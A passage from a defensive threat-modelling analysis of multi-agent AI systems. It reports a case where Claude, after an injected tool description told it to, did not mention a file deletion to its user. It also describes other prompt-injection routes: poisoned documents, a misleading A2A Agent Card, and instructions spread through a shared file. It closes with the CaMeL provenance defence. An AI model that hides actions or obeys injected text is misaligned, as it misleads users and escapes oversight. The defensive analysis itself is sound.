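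| Altered tool code | Claude Sonnet 4 with a terminal tool | A hidden deletion in the code and an instruction in the description | The tool deleted a file, and Claude didn't mention it | Counterparty, as the tool's supplier |
| Misleading Agent Card | The A2A project's sample client and two agents | Boasts and an instruction on one agent's card | The client always chose that agent | Counterparty, as a remote agent |

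The positions in the last column are not the researchers' own. The researchers class all four MCP attacks as malicious tools, but only two involved changing a tool. The poisoned document reached Claude through tools that worked as intended, so a company whose only defense was vetting every tool would still have been exposed.

No attacker was on the network in any of the five. Encrypting every link would have left all the outcomes the same.

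The MCP results show that these attacks were possible, but not how often they work. Kong and colleagues report no success rates and tested no other models for comparison. The Claude models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. The demonstrations also differ in how much they show about the model. In the test with the altered code, the tool itself carried out the deletion and would have done so whatever Claude thought of it. Claude contributed only by keeping quiet afterwards. Without the instruction in the description, it listed the remaining files, which could have exposed the deletion.

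The test with the poisoned document was unusually favourable to the attacker because the user told Claude to perform any actions that the search returned. Claude could reasonably have taken this as permission. In a stricter test, the user would have asked only for information.

The A2A test has the most detail. Before the change to the card, the researchers sent the client the same request 20 times, and its choice varied between the two agents. Afterwards it always chose the hostile one, though they don't say how many times they repeated the request. The user had asked for a flight booking through "the most feature-rich agent", and the hostile card claimed the richest features, so the client was arguably following the user's request based on false information. The card also contained a direct instruction to select this agent first. Because the researchers added the claim and the instruction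 together, the test can't show which of them changed the client's choice.

It would also be a stretch to call this a flaw in A2A itself, because a different client could have ignored the card's prose and still followed the protocol. Claims about the protocol need an analysis of its specification. *A2ABreak* (2026), which builds on methods that model a protocol as a set of states and permitted steps, found no earlier analysis of this kind for any single agent protocol. A threat model can use both a demonstration on a sample client and an analysis of a specification if it keeps them separate, because they support different conclusions.

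### The Lisbon system under four definitions

The record lets us count what a definition leaves out. We start with the narrowest definition, which treats communication as whatever agents send each other directly. In the Lisbon system, this covers only the three A2A links, out of 13 in total.

The definition by Kong and colleagues, read loosely, covers every link with an agent at one end. That is 12 links, all except the call from T1 to X. The strict reading also requires a standard protocol, which excludes the four links to S and leaves 8.

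The widest definition counts any path by which one party can influence another. It covers all 13 links, as well as paths made of several links. The specialist agents A1, A2 and A3 have no direct links to each other, but any two can exchange content through S without involving A0. This matters if the designer relies on A0 to supervise them.

If the fare remark contains a hostile instruction, that instruction can travel four hops, from X to T1, T1 to A1, A1 to S, and S to A2.

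| Definition | Links covered, of 13 | Hops covered, of 4 | Which hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent-to-agent links only | 3 | 0 | None |
| Kong and colleagues, loose reading | 12 | 3 | T1 to A1, A1 to S, S to A2 |
| Kong and colleagues, strict reading | 8 | 1 | T1 to A1 |
| Any path of influence | 13 | 4 | All |

The strict reading covers more than half of the links but only a quarter of this route, so the share of links a definition covers is a poor guide to how much of an attack it would cover.

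More hops aren't automatically better, either. If a filter between T1 and A1 removes the instruction, the attack ends there, and the strict reading is enough. The later hops matter when the filter fails. Three filters that each catch nine attacks in ten would let just one in 1,000 through only if their failures were independent. In practice they won't be, because a sentence that gets past one filter will probably get past a copy of it on the next link. The better argument for covering S is that the text stays there. If A1's developers notice the attack and restart A1 with a clean context window, the instruction is still in the file, and A2 may read it the next day. Kong and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, in which agents copy corrupted text from a shared knowledge base into their memories and then write it back. They add that this is very hard to detect, because the writing comes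 from agents the system trusts.

The results also depend on the route. The remark could instead go from X to T1 to A1 and then to A0 in A1's ordinary A2A reply. Of these three hops, the narrowest definition covers one, both readings of Kong and colleagues cover two, and the widest definition covers all three. Since the strict and loose readings cover the same number of hops here, an analyst who tested only this route could conclude that plain files don't matter. This may well be the more dangerous route, since A0 has access to U's calendar.

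The working definition adopted earlier gives the same counts as the loose reading, with 12 links and three of the four hops going through S. An analyst can still use its record to find whoever writes the remarks, because the record lists X as a source.

The narrowest count depends on the word "brokered" in Reddy and colleagues' definition of agent-to-agent communication, which allows the broker to be a coordination service. If S counts as such a service, each of its four links is half of a brokered exchange. The count then rises from 3 to 7, and the definition covers two hops of the route through S instead of none. S arguably qualifies because the agents coordinate through it, but a broker normally receives a message for someone and delivers it, while S just keeps whatever the agents write. Excluding S is probably closer to the draft's intended meaning. Still, two teams could use the same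 definition and count 3 and 7 links, so anyone who adopts it should say whether shared files are brokers.

### A defence that depends on the list

An incomplete list can also undermine a defence that works correctly. A growing number of defences track where data came from and use this to decide what an agent may do with it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes how they connect sources, transformations and sinks (the places where data has an effect, such as a tool call). A rule can then depend on where a value came from as well as what it contains.

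One of the best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models and an ordinary program:

- A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees what the tools return.
- A second model reads the outside text and extracts values from it, such as a price. It can't call any tools.
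- An interpreter runs the planned program, keeps a record of where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

If A1 worked this way, the fare remark couldn't add a step to the plan, because the planning model would never read it. The remark could still cause the second model to extract the wrong price. The rules at the tool call are meant to limit the damage from such values.

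Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks, such as handling email or booking travel, with 629 security test cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence, which is a fairly modest loss. The guarantee is also stronger than a filter's success rate, because it depends on the interpreter's rules rather than on a model's ability to recognise an attack. But it holds only for the rules and sources that the designers gave the interpreter. AgentDojo tests one agent with its tools, so the 77% result is weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform in a system in which four agents share a file.

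The dependence on sources is easy to show. When a program combines two values x and y into z, the record for z has to include the sources of both:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

Let O be the set of sources that the designers have listed as outsiders. The interpreter stops a sensitive call, or asks the user, if any value v in the call has

sources(v) ∩ O ≠ ∅

In the Lisbon system, suppose that O = {X}, that every agent has an interpreter like this, and that A2 can book rooms. A1 combines A0's order with a fare and its remark and writes a note, whose sources are {A0, X}. What happens next depends on whether the designers thought of S as a channel:

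| How the designers treat S | Sources that A2's interpreter records for the note | Overlap with O | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a channel, with the sources stored beside each note | {A0, X} | {X} | A2 has to ask U before it books |
| As the system's own storage | {S} | None | A2 books without asking |

The interpreter works correctly in both cases, but in the second it stops tracking X because the analysis had no entry for the file. A team that used the strict reading to compile its sources would make this mistake. Adding S to O would fix this quickly, but A2 would then have to ask U about every booking that relied on any note, even a note of U's own budget.

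Storing the sources also has a drawback. A union never removes anything, so the sets can only grow. After a few weeks, most notes in S could have X among their sources, and A2 would again be asking U about nearly everything. Designers can limit this by clearing values that pass a strict check. For example, a landing time in the form 23:00 can't hold an instruction, so the interpreter could drop X from its sources for the purpose of this rule, although the time might still be wrong.

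*Beyond Pattern Matching* proposes a simpler version of the idea, a wrapper that labels a piece of text with its source and keeps the label as a program cuts or joins the text. This works until a language model reads the text and writes something new, because the wrapper can't track which words influenced the answer. The safe assumption is that everything in the context window did, which makes the sets grow even faster.

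### The price of the widest definition

The widest definition covers every hop, and the main reason to use a narrower one is to reduce the amount of work. A system built like the Lisbon example with n specialist agents has 3n + 4 links, and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of specialists can reach each other through the file. That makes 13 links and 3 pairs with three specialists, and 64 links and 190 pairs with 20. The narrowest definition would give only 20 links in the larger system. These figures don't include covert channels such as delays on a shared machine.

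The other drawback is that the widest definition doesn't rank anything. U's calendar, the fare service and a note about the weather each get one entry.

The ranking has to come from somewhere else. MAESTRO, as the Cloud Security Alliance describes it, orders threats by their likelihood and potential impact. Likelihoods are hard to estimate for attacks that depend on a model's behaviour, so it may be easier to examine the two ends of each path, applying the earlier test for control at the start and asking what the last agent can do. A path from an anonymous author to an agent that can spend money or read the calendar comes first. In the Lisbon system, this would put the route from X to A0 near the top and the links between A0 and its own calendar program much lower, unless strangers can send U invitations.

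### Judging someone else's definition

Many analysts will inherit a definition from a standard, a supplier or an earlier report. A few checks on a small system will usually show whether it is good enough:

- Choose a route by which a stranger's text could reach an agent with valuable permissions, and count the hops that the definition covers. Then try a route that passes through a file.
- Imagine moving a shared file behind an MCP server. If the file's links then become communication, the definition depends on the technology and not on the risk.
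- See whether the user's link is included, and whether pasted text would count as the user's own.
- Find out whether "sender" means the author of the content or the last program that handled it.
- Look for an attacker in each position: on the network, as a counterparty and inside the content. A definition written with only the network in mind will often lead to a plan that consists of encryption.
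- For each exchange that the definition excludes, ask whether it still appears anywhere as a source.
- Give the definition to two people, have them count the links separately, and compare their lists. If they disagree about a word such as "brokered", settle its meaning before the analysis begins.
- Ask how the team will decide what to examine first. If the only answer is the definition itself, it is probably leaving out risks that nobody has assessed.
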